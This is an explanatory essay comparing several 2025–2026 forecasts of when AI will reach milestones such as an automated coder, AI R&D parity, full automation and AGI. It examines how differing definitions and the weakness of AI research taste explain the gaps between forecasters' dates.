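AI R&D parity doesn't require good research taste. Suppose a laboratory produces four units of research a year. With only 2020-era AI, it would produce one, because people would have to write all the code. Without people, it would produce two, because the AI chooses experiments half as well as they do. The laboratory has reached parity because it would lose more output without its current AI than without its people, even though losing its people would halve its output.

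Redwood Research's Greenblatt uses a stricter standard for full automation, under which dismissing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. In April 2026 he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%, and put parity by then at 30%. Since full automation implies parity, he must think that if parity arrives by then, full automation probably will too. If progress is that fast, poor taste would not hold AI back for long.

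In May, Clark put the probability of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. A slow and wasteful system could meet that definition, so it is closer to adequacy than to Greenblatt's standard. The different definitions may explain much of the difference between 60% and 26%.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The second is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI moved earlier by about a year and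 a half. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives Lifland's previous median for expert-level AI as January 2035, so his new one is around mid-2033.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects to wait much longer. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's dates assume that this agreement happens.

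| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Cotra, quoted by Redwood Research | AI R&D parity | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026 | AI R&D parity | Early 2031 |
| Cotra, quoted by Redwood Research | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
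| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026 | Parity in AI production and in war | Late 2034 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Expert-level AI | About mid-2033 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The gaps between a forecaster's median dates for successive milestones exaggerate how long the forecaster expects the later steps to take. Greenblatt's median dates for parity and expert-level AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, his median wait between them is only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and together these chances push the later median back. The 1.75-year figure is the nearest thing to an estimate of how long the second step of the two-step route would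 last.

Taste matters least for the automated coder dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about those dates mainly because Kokotajlo thinks time horizons double every 4 months and Lifland thinks they double every 4.5. Taste matters more for AI R&D parity, and much more for full automation. The AGI and expert-level forecasts depend on judgment in every field, including fields where companies have few rewards to train on. The panel's dates are more than ten years later than Lifland's. Different standards can't easily explain this gap, because the panel's milestone only requires better results than a 90th-percentile professional, while Lifland's requires the level of top experts, with a few exceptions.

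Parity in AI production depends more on robots. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most of today's humanoid robots can't do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI may never be able to sustain itself without people, while Cotra thinks it will be able to soon.

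All of these forecasts are unstable. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years. He raised his estimate in April 2026, mainly because agents had succeeded at large software projects that were easy to check, though he counted their poor taste as evidence against the increase. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a later post of his whose title suggests he would radically shorten his timeline if AI had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

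The AI Futures Project slightly shortened its forecasts in August, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development. It now also estimates when an automated coder will arrive from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that coding with AI is now 2 times its normal speed, and he expects an automated coder to correspond to about 20 times. He assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the coder would arrive in spring 2028. The time-horizon and revenue methods gave similar dates, but none of the three methods measures taste.

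In the AI Futures Model, taste mainly affects what happens after that. Early results from P-Zero Research found Claude Opus 5 about level with human experts in research taste on checkable tasks. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves by about a tenth, and his estimate of the best researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. But taste should improve fastest on checkable tasks. If it improves more slowly on tasks that have no score, the wait between an automated coder and expert-level AI will be longer than these estimates imply.
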